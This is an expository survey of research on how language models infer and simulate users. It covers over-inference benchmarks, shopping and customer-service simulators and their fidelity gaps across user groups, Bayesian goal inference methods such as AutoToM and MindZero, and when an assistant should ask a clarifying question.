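MirageBench is a demanding test. It gives the model only three facts about a user, which leave most of the user's profile unmentioned, and an assistant with months of messages would have less to invent. A user who asks what a model thinks her apartment looks like is also inviting a guess, but the categories don't account for whether the model presents its answer as a guess. A claim that the apartment "probably" has a modern design still counts as a stereotype.

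The scoring is too strict about the request itself. A request for a weekend itinerary is good evidence that the user is planning a trip, but the judge is not allowed to use it, so "The user is planning a weekend trip" counts as fabricated. Sun and colleagues argue that a deployed system has no privileged access to a user's intent, although they accept that their rates are an upper bound for such tasks. Their argument is weak because a system can read the request without privileged access.

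Guesses that turn out to be true are harder to deal with. If the software engineer does live in a modern apartment, the claim is still an over-inference, because the model had no way of knowing. Yet patterns across groups can be informative. According to *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash identified people's gender with 76% accuracy from the advertisements they had seen. A Bayesian system would use such a pattern as a prior, and a system that ignored it would predict less accurately. Similarly, GPT-4o rated the memory "User likes Nirvana" as weakly supported by the ChatGPT user's request "Give me bands like Nirvana", but most people who make that request probably do like Nirvana.

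*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that adding a demographic profile raised average accuracy for five of seven models, by up to 0.27, but only by making responses for members of the same group more alike. Real conversation histories partly offset this effect. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech models with less gender stereotyping also tended to adapt less when users wanted them to.

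Sun and colleagues' rule is right for MirageBench itself. The benchmark's users are invented, and its designers deliberately made a third of them defy expectations, so how often a guess matches their profiles is weak evidence of how often it would be true of real people. A language model also wrote 72 of the 150 profiles, so rewarding true guesses could reward a model for sharing another model's clichés.

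The rule is too strict for an assistant in use, where the fault is presenting a guess as a fact. Suppose an assistant records a 76% chance that each of 100 customers is a woman, and 76 of them are. Its estimates are well calibrated, and it can change them when a customer says otherwise. If it instead records all 100 as women, it is still right about 76 of them, but its memory doesn't show that it was guessing, and it will treat 24 men as women.

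Users may not welcome a model's guess about them, even if it is well calibrated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as both central to personalisation and a growing privacy risk. If an assistant correctly infers from a user's questions that she is pregnant, she may still not want it to store that information.

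## Do simulated users behave and decide as real users do?

An assistant's notes about a user can follow from everything she has told it and still not help predict what she will do. One way to test whether they help is to have a language model act as the user. If the model has understood a shopper from her past visits, it should be able to predict what she does on the next page, including when she gives up and leaves. A user simulator is a language model instructed or trained to act as a user, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the real users it stands for.

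Companies mostly want simulators because testing a website or customer-service program on simulated customers costs far less than recruiting people. Comparing a simulator's predictions with real behaviour also tests how well the model interprets users. A wrong prediction shows that the model failed somewhere. It may have misinterpreted the user, or it may have interpreted her correctly but failed to work out what she would do. The second failure occurred in the models that recognised a shopper was unaware of the mouldy crisps but predicted that she would report them. A correct prediction is weaker evidence of success, because different explanations of a user's behaviour often predict the same click.

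### How a simulator is built

Most simulators combine a profile, a memory and an instruction. The profile describes the person and may come from a survey, an interview or a language model's summary of their log. The memory holds what has happened so far, such as the pages seen and the actions taken on them. The instruction sets the role, the permitted actions and how to end the session. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender systems, describes the profile and the memory as the main concerns of designers who want realistic behaviour.

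*Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping simulator that instructs a language model to act as a real Amazon customer. The model receives a persona describing the shopper, her earlier actions and the code of the current web page, with a name for every button and link. It writes a short reason for her next step and then the step itself, which can be typing text, clicking something or closing the window. The prompt also tells the model, in capital letters, not to rely on the persona. A persona can be a poor guide to a particular purchase, since a shopper described as careful with money may spend more freely on a wedding present.

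*ShopMind* (2026) adds a step in which the model updates the shopper's mental state before choosing an action. A companion method infers mental states from real behaviour. These inferred states improved predictions of what real users would click, but this does not show that the users had those mental states.

In *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) have people play a shopper from a written persona and compare their choices with those of a model playing the same persona. A difference may come from the model, a vague persona, an incomplete task description, the person's own reading of the role, or chance. They therefore treat a single comparison as a way to find faults, not as proof that a simulator works.

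### One person or a whole population?

A study of simulator fidelity has to specify whether it measured the match to individual decisions or to the behavior of the whole population, because a simulator can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that 30% of visits to a shop end in a purchase. A simulator that assigns purchases to a random 30% of visits matches the overall rate exactly, but it is right about any particular visit only 58% of the time. A simulator that never predicts a purchase is right about 70% of visits, but it is useless for estimating sales because its estimate is always zero.

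In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measure several kinds of similarity between simulated and real users, using 64,729 shopping sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian platform. In the most individual test, the simulator receives each moment of a real session and predicts that user's next action. In the others, it shops freely until it ends the session, so an early mistake can change everything that follows. They then compare session length, the behaviour of groups of similar users, and overall rates of clicking and adding items to the basket. Even the test they call personalisation compares groups, based on how active users are, how readily they buy and how varied their purchases are.

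The researchers also tested whether each simulator could reproduce the difference that the platform had found between two ways of recommending products in a live test. Their own simulator came closest. During its training, a "teacher" model guided its choices using a summary of the intent behind each whole session, written by another language model.

### Predicting a shopper's next click

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict individual customers' actions, using 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 customers who had agreed to share their data. The models received the pages and actions up to some point in a session and predicted the next action. Among the models that were only prompted, DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 11.86% of its predictions correct, followed by the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 11.69%.

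The measure is strict. A prediction counts only if it gets the kind of action, the exact button or link, and any typed words right. A model gets no credit if it predicts a search for "tea kettle" when the customer types "kettle for tea", or if it picks the second of two nearly identical kettles when she clicks the first. Some real actions are slips that the same customer might not repeat. The models also saw only the text of each page, not the pictures. Nobody knows how well a person would do at this task, so the 12% score does not show how much the models failed to understand.

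Predicting whether the customer will buy something or leave is easier, and the strictness of the measure doesn't explain the model's low score on it. DeepSeek-R1's F1 score for purchases was 20%. About 14% of all sessions ended in a purchase, so if the test sessions were typical, predicting a purchase every time would have scored about 24%.

The models' overall behavior also differed from that of real customers. Customers searched 2.8 times per session on average and rarely used filters. When "disney gift" gave poor results, one customer searched for "disney gift card", whereas Claude clicked on a product. Models with only a prompt tended to keep their first search, use too many filters and buy too often. Lu and colleagues suspect that this is because models are trained and tested on completing tasks, which gives them little reason to browse and leave without buying.

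Training on real sessions raised Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 4.25% to 16.67%, and to 17.26% when the training data included a reason for each action. Its F1 score for purchases reached 34%. It also learned to correct its searches and to leave without buying. Lu and colleagues conclude that simulators may already be good enough for trying out a website's design, but not for A/B tests, where a small error in how often people click can reverse the result.

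### Do shoppers' own reasons help?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the reasons in that training data. Given each page and the customer's action, it wrote a plausible explanation, using recordings of other shoppers thinking aloud as examples. To collect real reasons, Wang, Lu and colleagues (*OPERA*, 2025) had Amazon customers install a browser extension and shop as usual for four weeks. The extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pages. It also asked them to explain some of their actions, each chosen with a probability of 8%. The participants completed a survey about their background, personality and shopping habits, and some gave a 20-minute interview.

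The resulting dataset, OPeRA, contains 692 sessions from 51 people, with 28,904 actions and 604 stated reasons. Removing scrolling and other minor actions left 5,856 actions and 207 reasons. The researchers tested four models on 902 of these actions, with and without the extra information.

| Model | Persona and reasons | Reasons only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
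| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.8% |

Neither the persona nor the stated reasons changed the share of exact predictions by more than about one percentage point. The reasons did help GPT-4.1 predict whether a shopper would click, type or leave. But fewer than 4% of the actions had a stated reason, so the reasons could add little to most predictions. The experiment did not test how well a model would predict actions if every one had a stated reason.

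Claude and Llama never predicted that a shopper would leave, although shoppers left 40 times in the test. Lu and colleagues found the same bias towards finishing the task.

Customer-R1 tests whether a model can learn to use the persona. Much of the same team trained Qwen2.5-7B on the OPeRA sessions, using invented reasons where real ones were missing. Before training, the model predicted 7.3% of actions exactly. Training on the recorded actions raised this to 35.1%, and adding reinforcement learning, which rewarded exact predictions, raised it to 39.6%. Harder predictions received more points: 2,000 for the right typed text, 1,000 for most clicks, and 1 for a click on the reviews or for correctly predicting that the shopper would leave.

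Reinforcement learning without the earlier training improved the model's prediction of single actions, to 24.7%, but the model never predicted that a shopper would leave without buying. The earlier training prevented this because it led the model to give rare actions a reasonable probability before reinforcement learning began.

The next table shows how the best model performed when the researchers changed the information it was given. The last column shows how well it predicted whether a shopper would end a session by buying something or by leaving.

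| Information | Exact next action | End of session (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and reasons | 39.6% | 79.5% |
| Reasons only | 37.8% | 59.7% |
| Neither | 34.2% | 67.4% |
| Another shopper's persona, with reasons | 28.9% | 48.4% |

Wang and colleagues cite the last row as evidence that the model simulates a particular person. A wrong persona lowered performance by over ten percentage points, so the model evidently relied on the description. But the right persona improved performance by only 1.8 points over having none. Removing the persona seems to have lowered the end-of-session score more, but removing the reasons as well partly reversed that drop, which suggests that this score is unstable with so few sessions.

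The persona could also just identify the shopper. If the training data included other sessions by the same shoppers, the model could have learned what the person with a given persona usually clicks without learning how thrift or brand loyalty affects shopping. Testing the model on shoppers absent from the training data would distinguish these possibilities.

The reasons helped more with exact predictions, adding 3.6 points to the version without a persona. Claude wrote most of them, so a plausible reason can improve predictions whether or not it was the shopper's own. Lu and colleagues intended their invented reasons to raise accuracy and did not expect them to reproduce anyone's thinking. They recommend real think-aloud recordings for work that needs to explain why people act.

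### Customers who are too polite

In conversation, a simulator has to decide how much to reveal, how to phrase it and how to respond when the other side makes a mistake. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test for AI service agents. In each task, a customer contacts an airline or a shop with a request, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and the agent has to carry it out within company policy. A language model usually plays the customer, but in this study people also played the same customers with the same agent, and rated it afterwards.

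The researchers combined six scores out of 100 into one index. Four cover the customer's behaviour: style, amount of information, expressions of doubt, and reactions to problems. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and with real participants, and the sixth compares their ratings of the agent. For each feature of behaviour, with *M* as the simulator's rate and *H* as the human rate, the score is

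100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

Equal rates score 100. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and GPT-4o in 1%, which gives a score of about 7.

| Share of turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which makes 92.7 a more realistic target than 100. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might write only that she needs help with a return. When the agent failed, people complained, but simulators politely tried something else.

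All this makes the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent as much more humanlike than people did when judging the same conversations.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, ahead of the newer and stronger GPT-5.1 at 73.5, and GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o. Fidelity tended to rise with general ability only within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored between 46.9 and 67.2, partly because they had trouble following the complicated instructions. In a small trial with GPT-5 mini, the researchers added their findings about real customers to the prompt. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

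The index measures how closely a simulator matches people as a group, so a simulator could score well by being curt in 29% of its messages even if it were curt in the wrong conversations. The human baseline is also limited because the participants were playing a role. Someone pretending to have lost a suitcase has less reason to be angry than someone who has lost one, so real customers may differ from simulators even more.

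### One simulated customer for everyone

An average across users can also hide how badly a simulator represents some of them. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks in τ-bench. GPT-4o played the service agent in every conversation and also played the simulated customer. The researchers removed clues about identity and manner from the instructions, so the same generic customer represented participants from all four countries.

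The researchers grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how many of five simulated attempts succeeded. At each level, they calculated the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator, then averaged these differences. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Average gap from simulation (percentage points) | Agent's success rate |
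|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulator came closest to speakers of Standard American English. Across all ages in the United States, its gap was 11.7 points for them and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent's success rate was also 11 points lower with AAVE speakers, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the difference in success rate was 19 points, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. All speakers of Standard American English in the study were white and all AAVE speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between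 the groups. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. On the hardest ones, all five simulated attempts had failed, but people succeeded 31% of the time. Five attempts can all fail partly through bad luck, so a sixth simulated attempt would sometimes have succeeded too. The choice of tasks cannot explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated attempts.

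Conversations with people and with the simulator also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the customer alone, for example because the customer misunderstood something or forgot a request, compared with 40% of those with the simulator. A developer who saw only the simulation would put too much effort into fixing the agent's mistakes and too little into helping confused customers.

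Seshadri and colleagues measured how well one simulated customer represents different groups. They did not test whether a model given a good description of an older woman from Atlanta could imitate her, which would require comparing the model's responses with hers.

### Customers who decide not to buy

Real customers change their minds, but a participant instructed to return a pair of shoes cannot decide to keep them. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations in which customers were free to change their minds. An AI sales agent was trying to sell the customers, who were parents in China, a matchmaking service for their adult children, and 793 of the conversations ended in a payment.

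Chen stopped each real conversation just before one of the parent's messages and had Claude, playing a parent with the same background, write that message instead. The simulated and real parents therefore replied to the same messages from the agent. If the simulator had chatted freely with the agent, one eager reply would have changed what the agent wrote next, and the conversation would soon have had little in common with the real one. Another language model scored both replies on a scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). Since both replies had the same history and judge, a difference between them most likely comes from the simulator.

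Chen did this at three points in each of 374 conversations, about half of which had ended in a payment. The table shows how the judge classified the replies.

| Replies | Real non-buyers | Simulated non-buyers | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering a purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Simulated non-buyers resisted about half as often as real ones. Where one parent wrote "Busy", the simulator asked how much the service cost. But simulated non-buyers seemed about to buy no more often than real ones (4.3% in both groups). On the five-step scale, the simulator placed non-buyers 0.40 too high on average and buyers only 0.09 too high. A DeepSeek simulator made similar errors, and so did Claude when a DeepSeek model was the judge.

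One possible remedy is to tell the simulator that it may be bored, impatient or uninterested. With this instruction, simulated non-buyers resisted almost as often as real ones, and the average error across all conversations fell from 0.24 to −0.04. Overall, the simulator resisted about as often as people do, but often in the wrong conversations. It now placed buyers 0.19 too low and still placed non-buyers 0.10 too high, so the difference between the two groups' errors hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29.

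Chen argues that a faithful simulator would reduce this difference to zero, and that no prompt can achieve this because models have learned to be cooperative. The first claim sets too high a standard, because a simulator has no information about how a conversation will end. For example, two parents may have the same background and have had the same conversation so far, but one is about to write "Busy" and will never pay, while the other is about to ask the price and will pay next week. Even a perfect simulator could only produce each reply half the time, so it would seem too interested compared with the non-buyer and too reluctant compared with the buyer. The simulator with the extra instruction made both of these errors.

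Some of the remaining difference may therefore reflect ambiguity in the conversations that even a better model could not remove, but the study cannot show how much. It would help to know how well experienced salespeople guess the next reply from the same conversations.

The original simulator's lack of resistance is still a fault, because an agent trained on simulated customers could learn to pitch too often. After a sales pitch, 45% of real parents seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. The study may understate the problem, because Chen compared only messages that parents sent, and many people turn down an offer by no longer replying.

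### Training better descriptions of users

The simulators so far worked from user descriptions that nobody had tested for how well they help a model imitate someone. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write such descriptions. It reads a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, then describes the user's task and, separately, how the user generally behaves. A second model uses the description to play that user with a new assistant. A judge compares the result with the original conversation and lists what the description missed, such as the user's habit of mentioning requirements one at a time. UserRepGen-4B revises the description using this list and is trained to produce the revised version on the first attempt.

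GPT-5.4 mini rated how faithfully the simulated users behaved on 700 conversations, using a scale from 1 to 10. Simulated users based on descriptions from the untrained model scored 3.41, those based on descriptions from the much larger GPT-5.5 scored 3.90, and those based on descriptions from UserRepGen-4B scored 4.95. When researchers compared 100 pairs of simulations, their judgments matched GPT-5.4 mini's on 88.

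Training therefore closed about 23% of the gap between the untrained model's score of 3.41 and a perfect 10. A real user who started the same conversation again would not behave identically, so a perfect score may be out of reach and the true share may be somewhat larger. Revising the untrained model's descriptions ten times, with new feedback each time, raised its score to 6.10, which closed 41% of the gap, but this requires simulating and judging every conversation repeatedly.

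These scores come from an easy test, because the writer of the behaviour description had read the conversation that the simulator was trying to reproduce. In a harder test, Mehri and colleagues took 147 people with at least two conversations each and used a description of each person's behaviour in one conversation to simulate the other. Using a description of a different person made the simulation more realistic than using none, mainly because it stopped the simulator from behaving like an assistant. Using a description of the same person brought a further but modest improvement. Most of the total improvement came from information about how people in general talk to chatbots.

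The simulated population also became more varied. The distance between the distributions of real and simulated behaviour, where 0 means they are identical, was 0.315 with the untrained descriptions and 0.273 with the trained ones.

The trained descriptions contain fewer broad labels such as "goal-oriented" and more instructions about what the user does and avoids doing. Recording these habits in more detail improves a simulation, even without a better account of the user's motives. Habits can still identify a person. In another test, GPT-5.4 mini tried to pick out a user's second conversation from among four. It succeeded for 75 of the 147 people when given only the trained descriptions of behaviour, for 57 with the untrained descriptions, and for 65 with the full conversations. Guessing would have given about 37.

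## What helps to choose between rival explanations of the same behaviour?

The same habit can have several explanations. A system can keep them all open until the evidence favours one. It can also look for evidence that would distinguish between them, or show the user its interpretation and let her change it.

### Inferring goals by reversing a plan

Cognitive scientists use Bayesian inverse planning to model how people work out one another's beliefs and goals. The method assumes that a person sees part of the world, forms beliefs from what she sees, and does what would achieve her goal if those beliefs were true. It then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from her action to the beliefs and goals that would make it probable.

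In a simple version, with *g* for a goal, *a* for the action and *o* for what the person has seen,

P(*g* | *a*) ∝ P(*g*) × Σ P(*a* | *g*, *o*) × P(*o*)

The sum covers everything she might have seen, and ∝ stands for the scaling step in Bayes' rule.

Suppose a customer buys an expensive frying pan without opening the page that shows a cheaper one. Suppose also that 60% of customers want the cheapest pan and 40% want a good brand. Customers who want the cheapest pan would buy the expensive one 5% of the time if they had seen the cheaper one, and 80% of the time if not. Customers who want a good brand would buy the expensive pan 80% of the time in either case. A program that treats the customer as having seen everything gives a 91% probability that she wanted a good brand. If it instead allows only a 10% chance that she saw the cheaper pan, that probability falls to 42%.

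Until recently, researchers had to specify by hand which beliefs and goals such a program should consider. These programs therefore worked only in the situations their designers had planned for. Lumière had the same limitation.

### How AutoToM builds its own list

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, for this design work. Given a story and a question about what a character believes or wants, the model first extracts what an onlooker could observe, such as actions and speech. It then picks the mental variables the question seems to require, such as a belief and a goal, and proposes a few possible values for each.

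Next, the model estimates how likely each value is and how likely the person's actions would be if that value were true. The program drops the least likely values and combines the remaining estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another mental variable. If no variable helps enough, it takes the person's previous action into account and tries again.

The program decides when to stop by calculating

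*U* = −*H* − 0.02 × *n*

where *H* is the uncertainty of the answer and *n* is the number of hidden mental variables. With two possible answers, *H* is 0.693 if they are equally probable and 0 if one is certain. The program accepts the answer once *U* reaches −0.693.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them while she isn't looking, and she then starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. GPT-4o first proposed a setup that included what Kavya had observed and believed, but not what she did. This gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought the roses were fresh and a *U* of −0.733, so the program continued. It added her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action of using these roses, which raised the probability to 0.97 and *U* to −0.195.

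The threshold requires better than even odds but not near certainty. With two hidden variables and two possible answers, the program would have stopped at a probability of about 64%.

The table shows the share of questions answered correctly on five tests.

| Test | Subject of the questions | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where characters think an object is | 77.0% | 88.3% |
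| BigToM | Beliefs and actions in everyday stories | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA | Beliefs and goals of someone searching a home | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | Whether people mean to help or hinder each other | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs | 50.0% | 72.5% |

AutoToM averaged 80.9% accuracy, against 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The method averaged 82.7% when people chose the mental variables by hand, so the language model chose them nearly as well. The largest gain came on MMToM-QA, the test most like an interaction history because it gives a sequence of actions around the home. AutoToM identified the person's goal in that test 62% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. The method needs about 30 calls to the language model per question.

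Unlike a log of clicks, these questions come with a list of possible answers, so the true explanation is always among the candidates.

### Where the likelihoods come from

AutoToM gets its likelihoods by prompting GPT-4o to label an action "likely" or "unlikely" for a person with a given belief and goal. This is close to the skill that GPT-4o lacked in the stories about mouldy crisps. Zhang and colleagues compensate by writing rules into the prompts, such as that a person is unlikely to observe events in another place, and that someone who wants to hinder others is likely to say something different from what they believe.

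Such rules suit these stories. A shop would need others, for instance about how often people buy presents. It would have to check them against real customers' behaviour, because careful arithmetic with wrong likelihoods only makes the answer look more precise.

A missing explanation is harder to detect than a wrong likelihood. Because the probabilities are scaled to sum to 100%, one listed explanation can reach 97% even if the true one is not on the list. If every listed explanation makes the behaviour very improbable, the total before scaling, P(*E*) in Bayes' rule, will be very low, and the list is probably incomplete. AutoToM's stopping rule does not use this total.

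Even the total does not show that an explanation is missing when a wrong one fits well. If a listener plays "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)" several times a week, the explanation that it helps him sleep accounts for the plays well, so the calculation gives no reason to add the possibility that he plays it for a dog. This problem disappears only where the rules fix the possibilities in advance, as in the word game in *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), where every player is either a spy or a citizen.

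### Training a model to keep several goals open

AutoToM is too slow for an assistant that has to react while someone is working. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to list several possible goals, with a probability for each, in a single step. Training requires records of what people did, but no statements of what they wanted.

For each goal *i* on its list, the model gives a probability *qᵢ*. A separate program then estimates the goal's prior, *Pᵢ*, and the likelihood *Lᵢ* of the observed actions if that were the goal. The reward is

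*R* = Σ *qᵢ* log(*Lᵢ* × *Pᵢ*) − Σ *qᵢ* log *qᵢ*

The first sum favours plausible goals that account for the actions. The second term favours spreading probability over several goals, which discourages the model from committing to one too early.

For a given list, the reward is highest when each *qᵢ* is proportional to *Lᵢ* × *Pᵢ*, as Bayes' rule requires. It then equals the logarithm of the sum of *Lᵢ* × *Pᵢ* over the list, so a model loses reward by leaving out a good explanation. In the frying pan example, if there is a 10% chance that the customer saw the cheaper pan, the maximum reward for a list with only "wants a good brand" is log 0.32, or −1.14. Adding "wants the cheapest pan" raises it to log 0.755, or −0.28.

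Unlike AutoToM's stopping rule, MindZero's training penalises the model for omitting plausible explanations. But the penalty can only teach the model to include explanations that it sometimes generates during training and that the scoring program scores as plausible. After training, nothing checks whether the list of explanations for a particular user is complete.

The source of the likelihoods depends on the setting. In a simple game where someone brings two coloured blocks together, a planning program calculates what a player with each goal would do. In simulated homes, a language model estimates the likelihoods and also supplies the priors, for example by giving a low score to the goal of putting an apple in the dishwasher. The language model's errors about people can therefore pass into the trained model.

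The researchers tested the models in an assistant that watches a simulated person work, infers the person's goal and helps. The assistant had to come up with the possible goals itself. The table shows how much faster the person finished with help.

| Model used by the assistant | Block game | Simulated homes |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Small Qwen model, trained with MindZero | 23.0% | 19.1% |
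| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

In the block game, the two large models changed their guesses so often that the assistant kept changing direction and never picked up a block.

In further tests in the simulated homes, keeping several possible goals open helped. The full version cut the time needed by 19.1%, compared with 10.3% for a version that named only the most probable goal and 5.2% for one trained without the term that spreads probability across goals. Removing the priors mattered less, reducing the saving to 17.0%. Without priors, a model can raise its reward by including every possible object in the goal, since such a goal is consistent with picking up almost anything.

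Twelve people also completed four household tasks in the simulation. They finished 2.6% faster with the untrained model, 19.7% faster with the trained one and 23.4% faster with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between Gemini and the trained model was not statistically significant, but a study with so few people could easily miss a real difference.

These goals are tasks such as setting a table, and the next action often helps to identify them. When someone picks up a second plate, they are less likely to be eating alone. Motives seldom become clear so quickly, and an assistant may have to wait months for an action that reveals the motive.

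### From web browsing to personality

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, applied a similar idea to 46 of the Amazon shoppers in the OPeRA dataset. For each action, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the alternatives on the page, then proposed beliefs that could explain the choice. When one shopper picked "Cashmere Vanilla (Tassel Ceramic)" from eight variants of a product, the model inferred that she "values subtle luxury", though she may just have liked vanilla.

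The system keeps up to 50 varied beliefs per shopper, and the model writes seven different personality portraits, each of which could explain all of these beliefs. For every trait, the prompt tells the model to consider whether the opposite trait would fit as well. The final score is a weighted average of the seven portraits. When the model rates the evidence as weak, the system moves the score towards the published population average. The system never calculates how likely the shopper's behaviour would be if a given portrait were true, so it resembles Bayesian inference only loosely.

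The researchers compared the results with the shoppers' own scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, using a scale from 1 to 5.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| One portrait (two methods) | 0.945 |
| Published population average for everyone | 0.836 |
| Seven portraits | 0.762 |
| Actual average of the 46 shoppers for everyone | 0.662 |

Using one portrait gave worse predictions than ignoring the shopping data and predicting the population average. Using seven did better, but giving all 46 people the group's true average scores, if they had been known, would have done better still. The system's predictions therefore showed little about how the shoppers differed from one another. Their average correlation with the shoppers' scores was 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26), compared with −0.10 and −0.01 for the two methods that used one portrait.

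Chen and colleagues conclude that considering several portraits is essential. But their method also moves uncertain scores towards the population average, which by itself should reduce the error of a system whose guesses tend to be too extreme. To find out how much the extra portraits contribute, they would have to apply the same adjustment to a single portrait.

The inferred personas also raised the share of exact predictions of a shopper's next action from 19.1% without a persona to 25.7%. The paper mentions holding out sessions only for a different test, so these personas may include episodes from the sessions they helped to predict. In that other test, the system predicted which product categories people would shop for. Its F1 score was 0.567, the same as for a model prompted to reason step by step about the raw log, but the system ranked the categories somewhat better. Building one persona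 cost about $79.

### Asking a question that separates the explanations

All these methods rely on the behaviour already in the log. A system that can interact with the user can also seek evidence that separates the explanations. For example, someone who reads articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or may want to improve her own serve. Offering her an article on serving technique would help to distinguish these explanations, because they predict different responses. Asking whether she enjoys reading about tennis would not help, because she would say yes in both cases.

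In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 asked some participants yes-or-no questions, asked others open questions, and gave others concrete cases to judge. Comparison groups wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or, for the articles only, labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants, about 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject.

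All participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from their earlier answers. Its score was the probability it gave to each participant's actual answer. The questioning methods beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also reflected how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though the difference for stealing bread was not statistically significant. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

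For email addresses, the written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People can often judge a case they would not have thought to mention, which is a reason to offer concrete choices as well as questions.

Offering users a choice can also help decide between explanations without asking them to explain themselves. If a music service can't tell whether a listener plays "Dog Music" to fall asleep or for a dog, it could offer a timer that stops playback after an hour. Someone falling asleep to the track might well use the timer, while someone leaving music on for a dog all day would not. Regular use would be good evidence for sleep, but ignoring the timer once would prove little, since many people ignore new features.

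### When is a question worth the interruption?

GPT-4 was prompted to choose the most informative question, but it did not calculate how much each one would reveal. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models without an explicit measure of uncertainty tend to ask safe, generic questions. In the paper's method, an assistant asks a question only when the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and help it carry out the task.

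Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, also take into account the effort a question demands of the user. They use a calculation from decision theory, in which the assistant works out how good the best action would be for each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the value of the best action without asking. If the difference is larger than the burden of the interruption, the assistant should ask.

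Suppose a sushi restaurant cancels a user's booking, and an assistant has to find a replacement. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that she wants sushi and a 40% chance that any restaurant would do. Another sushi restaurant is some distance away, and an Italian one is next door. The table gives each option's value to her on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Replacement | She wants sushi | Any restaurant will do |
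|---|---|---|
| Distant sushi restaurant | 10 | 6 |
| Italian restaurant next door | 2 | 10 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should book the sushi restaurant, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it can always choose an option worth 10. Asking therefore adds 1.6 points, so the assistant should ask if the interruption would subtract less than that. If it were 95% sure that she wanted sushi, asking would add only 0.2.

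The assistant therefore doesn't need to ask just because it is uncertain. The user may love sushi because it reminds her of a year in Tokyo or because she thinks it is healthy, but the assistant would book the same table either way. It can leave her motive unknown, as long as it doesn't record a guess as a fact.

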